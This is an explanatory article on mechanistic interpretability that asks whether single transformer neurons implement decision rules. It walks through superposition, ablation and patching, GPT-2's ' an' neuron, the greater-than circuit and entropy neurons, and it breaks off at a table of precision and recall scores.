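# Whether single transformer neurons implement decision rules, and how their circuits are verified

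## What a neuron computes and what it would mean for it to implement a rule

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that do simple arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training sets the numbers in those layers. People therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover what a model has learned by studying its internal mechanisms.

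The neuron is one of the smallest parts that such research examines. A decision rule has the form "if this condition holds, raise or lower this output." Some neurons near the end of a model seem to follow such a rule, because they fire when a particular condition holds in the text and then raise or lower the score of particular tokens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. Anyone who attributes a rule to a neuron has already chosen the neuron as the part, and that choice needs separate justification.

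### From text to logits

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. There is one such vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. If $r$ is the stream at one position before a pair of layers, the stream after them is

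$$r' = r + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's logit, or raw score. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore tend to measure the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. If these are the only two candidates and the logit difference is $d$, the correct token has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

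### The MLP layer, plain and gated

Each neuron in a plain MLP layer does two things. It computes a single number from the residual stream, and it adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. For neuron $k$,

$$a_k = f(w_k \cdot x + b_k), \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_k a_k v_k.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, after normalisation to a standard scale. The vector of input weights, $w_k$, determines what the neuron responds to, and $b_k$ is a constant. The function $f$ is the nonlinearity. The simplest choice is the ReLU, $f(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The vector of output weights, $v_k$, determines what the neuron adds, and the activation, the number $a_k$, determines how much of it.

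Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use a gated MLP instead, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights, the gate weights $g_k$. In Llama the activation is

$$a_k = \text{Swish}(g_k \cdot x)\,(w_k \cdot x).$$

Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU, with $\text{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. It is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$, and it dips slightly below zero in between. Gemma's neurons are gated in the same way but use the GELU, a similar curve, instead of Swish. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes the gate as controlling how much passes and the other factor as controlling what passes. Researchers measure a gated neuron at the same point as an ungated one. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, defines a gated neuron's activation as the single number that comes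 after the nonlinearity and multiplies the neuron's output weights.

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or output nothing. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a gated neuron can also subtract the vector, depending on the sign of $w_k \cdot x$ when the gate is open. In one of their examples, the gate weights detect that a verb is due next, and the input and output weights both lie along the direction for the token "review". When a verb is due, the neuron strengthens whichever lean the stream already has, towards "review" or away from it. One gated neuron may therefore need two rules, one for each sign, and a description that covers only the positive case is incomplete.

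### Why individual neurons are a natural unit

A vector of a thousand numbers can be described along any set of perpendicular axes, and it is not obvious that the axes used to store it mean anything. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not single out any set of axes. Everything that enters or leaves the stream passes through a matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the stream, rotate all those matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically (setting aside details of the normalisation).

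MLP activations are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −3 before a ReLU, which turns them into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about 4.24 and 0. The ReLU doesn't change these values, so rotating back gives 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0. The axes along which the nonlinearity acts are therefore part of the computation, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. The paper adds that a privileged basis only makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, and that they often don't.

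In trained models the contrast with the residual stream is less sharp than the theory suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that the stream's axes are not arbitrary in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the effect by matching each axis of one model's stream to the most similar axis in another's. The matched axes correlated at 0.27 on average, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was tiny but had the same sign in all twelve pairs of models. The best rotation they found produced far better matches than the original axes. They also warn that a "privileged" axis can carry more information than a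 random direction without having a single meaning.

### Superposition

The usual reason to doubt that a single neuron represents a single concept is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each concept its own almost perpendicular direction, though this causes some interference, meaning that the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. If most concepts are absent most of the time, they seldom interfere, and the benefit of storing more concepts outweighs the errors.

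Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small ReLU networks with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and a nonlinearity can remove much of that.

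If large models do the same with their neurons, many neurons will be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If someone inferred a decision rule from that neuron's responses to cat pictures alone, the rule would fit those pictures but miss the neuron's response to cars.

How much superposition occurs in large language models is disputed. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, a model stores two concepts in two neurons without superposition, but along directions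 halfway between the neurons' axes, so both neurons respond to both concepts.

The sharpest dissent comes from Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car concept seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. The essay now calls that reading a mistake because no later part of the network recovers the car concept. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main function. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons at 1.7% by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, and the essay acknowledges that the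 newer one depends on how many weak activations are counted. Neither figure shows whether a particular neuron has one meaning. The toy networks contained both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, so a claim that a neuron implements a rule needs evidence about that neuron.

### A neuron that computes AND

An invented example is a neuron with two yes/no inputs, which the residual stream carries along separate directions. The input $a$ is 1 if the sentence opened with a question word and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 if the sentence now looks complete and 0 otherwise. The neuron has an input weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, so with a ReLU its activation is $\max(0, a+b-1)$. Each unit of activation adds 3 to the logit of the question mark and nothing to the logit of the rival token, the full stop. The rest of the model always leaves the question mark's logit 1 below the full stop's.

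| Question word ($a$) | Sentence complete ($b$) | $a+b-1$ | Activation | Logit difference | Probability of "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | 0.88 |

The neuron implements the rule "if the sentence opened with a question word and is complete, raise the question mark's score". It needs the nonlinearity to do this. Without it, the activation would be $a+b-1$, and each input would shift the score by 3 points whether or not the other held. The neuron would then only add up evidence, and no choice of weights would make it compute an AND.

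The neuron also follows the rule cleanly only when each input is clearly present or absent. If the stream carries $a$ and $b$ as graded values, two partial signals of 0.6 give an activation of 0.2, and a single very strong signal of 2.5 gives 1.5 even when the other condition is absent. Someone who tested the neuron only on clear-cut sentences would miss this and report a perfect AND.

### Ablation and patching

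The example assumes that the neuron changes the model's answer. In a real model, researchers have to test this by overwriting an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The three usual choices of value give different results for the neuron above on a complete question.

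Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. The logit difference falls from +2 to −1, so the model prefers the full stop. The method is simple, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Zero is the usual value of this neuron. For a neuron whose activation is usually near 5, zero would be a large change, and the effect on the output might reveal little about what the neuron contributes.

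Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over some body of text, and the result depends heavily on which text is used. If the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the average activation is 0.25, the logit difference becomes −0.25, and the question mark still has a probability of 0.44. If the researcher averages over complete questions only, the mean is 1 and the ablation changes nothing, even though the answer depends on the neuron. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes averaging over all the text a model trained on, instead of only the text of the task under study.

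Resampling ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value on another randomly drawn input. With the same independent conditions, the replacement is 0 with probability 3/4, which flips the answer, and 1 with probability 1/4, which leaves the answer unchanged.

Activation patching also copies a value from another run, but the researcher chooses the second input deliberately, usually so that it differs from the first in one respect. Arora and colleagues use sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". For the invented neuron, the researcher could pair a complete question with the same question broken off halfway. Copying the activation from the broken-off question into the complete one removes the question mark. Copying in the other direction makes the model put a question mark in mid-sentence, which shows that the neuron can produce a question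 mark and that its absence can prevent one.

Researchers apply the same interventions to groups of components. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. It may contain attention layers and neurons from many layers. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that its components produce the behaviour and that the rest of the model contributes little to it.

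### What a claim about a rule neuron must show

A decision rule has a condition and a consequence. Saying that a neuron implements one also implies that the neuron makes a difference, so the claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence.

To implement a rule, a neuron must fire when the rule's condition holds and stay quiet when it does not. A collection of the texts on which it fires most strongly leaves out its weaker responses. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly on voyages in general and on the steam technology of the period. Whether "the text is about the Titanic" is the right condition therefore depends on what activation level counts as firing.

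The neuron's output weights must raise the score of the stated token relative to its rival. We can check this from the weights by taking the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the token's stored vector and subtracting the same quantity for the rival. The subtraction is necessary because a neuron that adds 3 to the scores of both the question mark and the full stop does not change the choice between them.

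Finally, the model's answer has to depend on the neuron, and only an intervention can establish that. It is tempting to think it follows. If the neuron fires at the right moment and pushes the right way, surely it contributes to the result? In the example it does, because the rest of the model leaves the question mark exactly 1 point behind. Keep the neuron as it is, with the same trigger and the same output weights, and change only its surroundings:

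| Surroundings, on a complete question | Logit difference with the neuron | After zero ablation | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the model has "?" behind by 1 | +2 | −1 | Yes |
| The rest of the model has "?" ahead by 4 | +7 | +4 | No |
| A second neuron has the same trigger and the same push | +5 | +2 | No |
| A later neuron subtracts whatever this one adds | −1 | −1 | No |

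When the question mark is already ahead by 4, the neuron raises the mark's probability only from 0.98 to 0.999. The neuron's activation would predict the model's answer very well, but removing the neuron would not noticeably change the output. An indicator neuron is one whose activation tracks a decision but can be changed without changing the decision.

With the duplicate, ablating either neuron alone makes it seem that neither matters, but ablating both brings the logit difference back to −1. The two neurons therefore implement the rule as a pair. Tests on single neurons will miss this wherever a model spreads a job over several neurons, as models commonly do. Even in the sparse circuits that Arora and colleagues found, controlling subject-verb agreement took about a hundred neurons.

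Cancellation is also a realistic possibility. What one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons that remove information this way, with output weights pointing roughly opposite to their input weights. Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. In the early-middle layers of every model, neurons tended to strengthen the direction they detect, and in the later layers they tended more towards removing it. A contribution that looks decisive from one neuron's weights may therefore never reach the logits.

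Conversely, the answer may depend on a neuron whose output weights point at no particular token, because neurons in later layers respond to what it added. Both complications have less room to arise when fewer layers remain, and neither arises for neurons in the last MLP layer. As Elhage and colleagues observe, the effect of those neurons on the logits is a simple linear function of their activations, apart from the final normalisation.

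## Finding late-layer neurons that push particular outputs

Searches for neurons that implement decision rules usually start near the end of a model. Few layers come after these neurons to change what they add, so their output weights largely determine which tokens they can make more likely.

Most of the known examples are also in the last layers. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) matched each token in GPT-2 Large's vocabulary to the neuron whose output weights fit it best, and these neurons clustered towards the end of the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) described a large family of late neurons that raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens, such as single-digit numbers or second-person pronouns. The neurons that lower probabilities tend to be in later layers than the ones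 that raise them. Gerstner and Schütze found the same concentration in the last layers of OLMo-7B, which has gated neurons.

### Reading the push from the weights

The stored vector that the model uses to score token $t$ is called its unembedding vector, $u_t$. Before the scoring, the final normalisation subtracts the stream's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a fixed learned scaling and shift. Researchers usually fold the fixed parts into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division. The direct logit contribution of neuron $k$ to token $t$ is then

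$$c_{k,t} = \frac{a_k\,(v_k \cdot u_t)}{\sigma}.$$

To find how much a neuron raises the logit of token $t$ relative to a rival $s$, we subtract its contribution to the logit of $s$ from its contribution to the logit of $t$. If the activation is 4, the dot products are 1.5 for $t$ and 0.5 for $s$, and $\sigma$ is 2, the neuron adds 2 to the logit difference.

Only $a_k$ and $\sigma$ depend on the text. The dot products $v_k \cdot u_t$ are fixed once training ends, so a researcher can compute them for every neuron and token without running the model. Gurnee and colleagues looked at how each neuron's values are distributed over the vocabulary. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are, so a high value means that the neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. The skew, or lopsidedness, shows whether the neuron makes those few tokens more or less likely. One neuron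 they describe lowers the probability of years, meaning every whole number between 1700 and 2050. In a gated model, the weights alone don't show whether a neuron raises or lowers a token's probability, because a negative activation reverses the effect.

The formula treats $\sigma$ as fixed, although the neuron itself helps to determine it. Suppose that the stream favours the correct token by 10 before normalisation, that one component supplies 6 of this, and that $\sigma$ is 2. The logit difference is 5, and the formula credits the component with 3. But removing the component also shrinks the stream. If $\sigma$ falls to 1.6, the remaining 4 gives a logit difference of 2.5, so the component was really worth 2.5. The exact direct effect requires normalising twice, with the component and without it:

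$$\text{DE}_{k,t} = \text{LN}(r)\cdot u_t - \text{LN}(r - a_k v_k)\cdot u_t,$$

where $r$ is the final stream and LN the final normalisation.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the shortcut with the true effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small (a head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer) on 1,000 stretches of text. On average, the shortcut was off by 49% of the size of the true effect. They then replaced each normalisation step with division by a constant, one step at a time, retraining the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to exactly zero, and the models became only slightly worse at predicting text. A single neuron usually changes the stream much less than a head does, so its error should usually be smaller, but the entropy neurons discussed below are an exception.

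The formula also leaves out whatever a neuron does through later layers, which matters for any neuron before the last MLP layer.

### Patching, gradients and firing rates

Output weights show what a neuron would push if it fired, but not which neurons produced a particular answer. The most direct way to find those neurons is to patch in activations from a contrasting input, one neuron at a time, and record how far each patch moves the logit difference. This is slow because GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, and a complete search takes one run per neuron for each pair of inputs. Researchers therefore tend to patch whole layers first, then individual neurons only in the layers that affect the logit difference. This can miss a layer whose neurons have effects that cancel out.

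First-order attribution replaces all those runs with an estimate. If $f$ is the logit difference, $a_k$ the neuron's activation on the input under study and $a_k'$ its activation on the contrasting input, then

$$f(a_k') - f(a_k) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\,(a_k' - a_k).$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial a_k$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. One run on each input and a single backward pass give the estimate for every neuron. If we set $a_k'$ to zero, the estimated drop in the logit difference is activation times gradient. For a neuron in the last layer, with $\sigma$ held fixed, the gradient is $v_k \cdot (u_t - u_s)/\sigma$, so activation times gradient equals the direct logit contribution. For neurons in earlier layers, the gradient also includes effects that pass through later layers, which the direct contribution omits.

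The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate, which can be badly wrong when there is a nonlinearity. For example, the invented neuron from the previous section fires only if a sentence opened with a question word and is complete. If we start with a sentence that meets neither condition and replace the part of the stream that carries both signals with the same part from a complete question, the neuron switches on and the logit difference rises by 3. The gradient estimate is zero, because the ReLU is flat at the starting point and a small change to either signal leaves the neuron off.

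Researchers had suspected that normalisation causes much of this error in real models. Baroni and colleagues tested this using versions of GPT-2 without normalisation. On 480 sentences in which the model must choose between names, they patched the residual stream before each layer and compared the real effects with the estimates. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate, which suggests that the error comes from the other nonlinearities. Two refinements, integrated gradients and RelP, are meant to reduce the error by changing how the gradient is computed.

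A search can also start from the condition instead of the output. The researcher picks two classes of input, decides what activation counts as firing, and looks for neurons that fire more often in one class than in the other. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) does something close to this for the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and counting a neuron as firing if its activation is more than 0.1 away from zero. Balogh compared each neuron's firing rate over all tokens with its rate on the tokens where a particular marker neuron also fired, then used Fisher's exact test to find the probability of so large an excess arising by chance. With 3,072 neurons to test, some would pass the usual 0.05 cutoff by chance, so Balogh divided the cutoff by 3,072 (the Bonferroni correction).

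Neuron 584 fired on 6.2% of all tokens and 8.3% of the marked ones, a ratio of 1.33, and easily passed Fisher's test. Neuron 1602 also passed, firing on 22.7% of all tokens and 24.4% of the marked ones. In a sample this large almost any difference is statistically significant, so the ratio is a better guide than the p-value. Fisher's test also treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens in an article are not. A neuron that fires in the right class may not push any relevant token, so a search by firing rates finds candidates only for the first half of a rule.

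### The " an" neuron

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" based on the next word. GPT-2 generates one token at a time, so it must choose the article before it generates the word that follows. In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo investigated how it does this and found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that makes the token " an" (with its leading space) more likely.

"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large because a suitable prompt was hard to find. The final prompt was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". Its first sentence is meant to make the model expect an article, since otherwise the model tends towards "picked up". With that sentence included, " an" had a probability of 64%.

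They began with whole layers. They read off the logits of " an" and " a" after each layer and saw the gap between them jump after the MLP in layer 31 (of 36, counting from zero). For the patching, they changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes the model prefer " a", and copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run one layer at a time. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does.

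Then they patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the apple prompt's logit difference, and patching the entire layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons together contributed almost nothing to this choice.

The weights fitted the patching result. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, and neuron 892's output weights have a higher dot product with the vector for " an" than with that of any other token. No other neuron in the model matches " an" as well. When the neuron fires, it adds roughly the vector for " an" to the residual stream.

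The evidence so far came from one pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy, perhaps because other neurons push " an" too. It also describes the model's predictions rather than the text itself, where " an" occurred about 12,000 times but was the top prediction only 1,500 times.

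Other tokens gave less clear results. The neuron that best matched " though" also pushed " however", so its activation predicted neither word cleanly. Miller and Neo then searched for exclusive pairs, in which the neuron and the token each match the other far better than any alternative. The five best pairs showed strong correlations between the neuron's activation and the token.

They said they still could not fully explain how GPT-2 determines when to use " an". They looked briefly at the neuron's input weights and found that the residual stream begins to align with them around layer 16, with no single layer responsible. The input weights also partly match " an", so the neuron may to some extent be boosting a decision already made in earlier layers. They had good evidence for the consequence of a decision rule and, on one prompt pair, for the neuron making a difference, but they had not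 found the rule's condition.

The following year, Neo and colleagues studied the "if" part of the rule. They took the best token-pushing neurons in the last layers of several models and collected the 20 texts on which each fired most strongly. To find which attention heads activated a neuron, they took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights. Some heads activate a neuron only in certain contexts. One activates the " as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as", and the neuron for "number" has one head for rankings ("number one") and another for identifiers ("passport number"). A neuron that pushes a single token can therefore have several triggers, each acting through a different head.

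The support for these descriptions is modest. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active, then used it to classify new texts. Its score averaged about 0.575 for heads in GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Zeroing a head lowered the token's probability more on texts where the head was active, a statistically significant difference, but the drop was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads may be doing the same job, or that backup heads take over.

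*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) answers the original question about articles more fully, in a different model family. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which call for "an accountant". They used transcoders rather than studying neurons directly. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active before the article appears. They feed into features that promote "a" or "an", which in this case make "an" more likely. So the model has at least partly selected the noun before it chooses the article.

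The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Zeroing the noun features made "an" less likely in cases that a model had got right, and multiplying them by five corrected many that it had got wrong, even in mid-sized models. Neither intervention did much where the right answer was "a", as one would expect if "a" is the default and only "an" needs a push. The effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the noun features could affect the logits only directly. Most of the influence therefore runs through the article features, which have roughly the same role as neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large. This work does not trace what activates neuron 892 itself.

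### Greater-than, which no single neuron computes

The " an" neuron is convenient because it pushes the same token whatever the context. Many behaviours require the output to change with the context. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. The model strongly favours end years after the start year. On average, the total probability of later years exceeded that of all the others by 82 percentage points.

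To find the components responsible, they replaced activations with those from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, which makes nearly every end year acceptable. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. This separates a layer's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. Four MLP layers near the end mattered most, and the balance shifts with depth:

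| MLP layer (the last is 11) | Performance lost when only the direct route changes | Performance lost when only the routes through later MLPs change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can affect the output only directly. Only three layers follow layer 8, but someone who looked only at the output weights of its neurons would still miss most of what the layer does.

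Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct contribution of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons. Most made almost no difference. But even the three most important neurons did not compute greater-than, and a look at the formula shows why they couldn't. For start year $y$, neuron $k$ changes the logit of end year $t$ by

$$\frac{a_k(y)}{\sigma}\,(v_k \cdot u_t).$$

The start year affects only the neuron's activation, which scales the same pattern over end years, $v_k \cdot u_t$, in every sentence. The activation can strengthen or weaken this pattern, or flip it if negative, but cannot shift it to different years. Greater-than requires such a shift, because the boundary between invalid and valid end years must be at 20 when the war began in 1720 and at 80 when it began in 1780.

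Several neurons together can do it. Consider an invented case with end years 1 to 4, in which neuron A has the fixed pattern (−3, +1, +1, +1) and neuron B has (−1, −1, −1, +3):

| Start year | A's activation | B's activation | Push on year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

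The pair gets start years 1 and 3 right. When the start year is 2, it doesn't separate year 2 from year 3, though the boundary should fall between them. A third neuron that fires only for start year 2, with the pattern (−1, −1, +1, +1), would fix this.

GPT-2's neurons behave roughly this way. The fourth most important one pushes the output towards later years whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. Hanna and colleagues found that the top ten neurons' contributions add up to a rough greater-than operation, which becomes sharper with the top 100 or 200. They measured these contributions without the final normalisation, but patching the direct routes, which includes it, gave the same patterns with different magnitudes.

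So the rule belongs to a group of neurons, and a one-sentence rule for any member would be wrong. Even for the group, "greater-than" slightly overstates what it does. When a sentence gives the year something ended and the correct completion is an earlier year when it started, GPT-2 still predicts later years, using the same components. These components are therefore active in more cases than those where the answer should be larger.

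Goodfire's later *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* suggests that the division of labour also depends on the tool. It studies the same task in GPT-2 Small with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each write to all later layers. Some of the features resemble the 2023 neurons. Others look more like entries in a lookup table. One pushes end years only when the start year is between 6 and 14, and another only when it is exactly 11. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it fires just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

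It is unclear how much of this variety comes from GPT-2 and how much from the method. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt with the start year 1711, which favours features specialised for years near 11. For several features, the logit reading also did not match the texts on which the feature fired most. One feature seemed to pick out the later year in a passage, judging by its top texts, but its logit pattern favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Goodfire tentatively attributes these mismatches to reading features one at a time, which ignores their interactions.

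### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have very large output weights, yet their dot products with the unembedding vectors are nearly the same for every token, so their direct push barely changes the probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if the neurons had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that raising these neurons' activations changes the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over tokens, and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

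It depends on a blind spot in the last step. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output does not reach the logits directly, but it does make the stream larger, and the final normalisation divides everything by the stream's size. If $v_k$ is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, which has $d$ dimensions, then (once the means are subtracted) the neuron changes the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to

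$$\sigma' = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + a_k^2\,|v_k|^2/d},$$

and multiplies every logit by $\sigma/\sigma'$, apart from fixed offsets. Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0, and so probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Doubling the standard deviation halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the model is much less sure.

The direct logit contribution holds $\sigma$ fixed, so it misses this effect. To test how much this matters, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons with and without $\sigma$ frozen and compared the changes in the model's loss (its prediction error). Freezing $\sigma$ made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons, which supports using the direct contribution for ordinary neurons. It made a large difference for the six entropy neurons they selected in GPT-2 Small, one of which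 is the marker neuron in Balogh's comparison. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

One of the six, neuron 2378, comes close to having a decision rule. When a passage repeats word for word, GPT-2 becomes very confident about the next token, and this neuron's activation changes markedly. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation during the repetition at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling an attention head that detects repetition sharply lowered the neuron's activation, so part of the trigger is known. The rule would be something like "if the text is repeating, be less sure". The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. A list of the tokens it promotes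 wouldn't reveal this, because the neuron doesn't favour any token.

The same study introduced token-frequency neurons, which also regulate confidence, but do so by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which a model defaults to when it has little other information. To test for these neurons in Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues ablated a neuron and then restored only the logits' component along the frequency direction. For some neurons, this removed much of the ablation's effect.

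A direct reading detects these neurons, but it shows their effect as spread thinly over the whole vocabulary, so a search for a few outlying tokens may miss them. The direction of their effect can also be misleading. Neuron 417 in layer 23, for example, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it brings the prediction closer to the overall word frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

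The GPT-2 models without normalisation later provided a direct test of how entropy neurons work. If these neurons work by changing $\sigma$, they should stop working once $\sigma$ is a constant. Baroni and colleagues found that the same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after normalisation was removed. Ablating them hurt the original model but had no effect on the altered one. The altered model was also overconfident, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of these neurons explains the whole drop. Retraining alone, with normalisation left in, also weakened the neurons somewhat.

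*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons also explain the difference in confidence between a base model and the same model after the further training that turns it into an assistant. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference. That conclusion may be too quick, since the study compared weights, and a neuron with the same weights can still fire more or less often after training has changed the layers before it.

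## Writing a neuron's trigger as a logical condition

Searches like these mostly show which tokens a neuron promotes but not when it fires, as with the " an" neuron. To complete the rule, a researcher has to turn a table of activations into a condition that others can check on new inputs.

The researcher lists the features a condition can use, such as "the previous token is a number", and decides what activation counts as firing. A person or an algorithm then combines features with AND, OR and NOT until the combination matches the neuron's behaviour on some of the inputs. The researcher then scores this condition on the remaining inputs. With hundreds of features to choose from, some combination will fit almost any sample by luck, which can be detected only on inputs not used in the fitting.

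### Scoring a condition

To score a condition, researchers treat it as a prediction of whether the neuron fires. Suppose that among 1,000 held-out inputs, the neuron fires on 50, the condition holds on 60, and both are true on 40. There are then 40 hits ($H$), 20 false alarms ($F$), 10 misses ($M$) and 930 inputs where the condition correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire ($C$).

| Score | What it measures | Value |
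|---|---|---|
| Precision | When the condition holds, how often does the neuron fire? | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Recall | When the neuron fires, how often does the condition hold? | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
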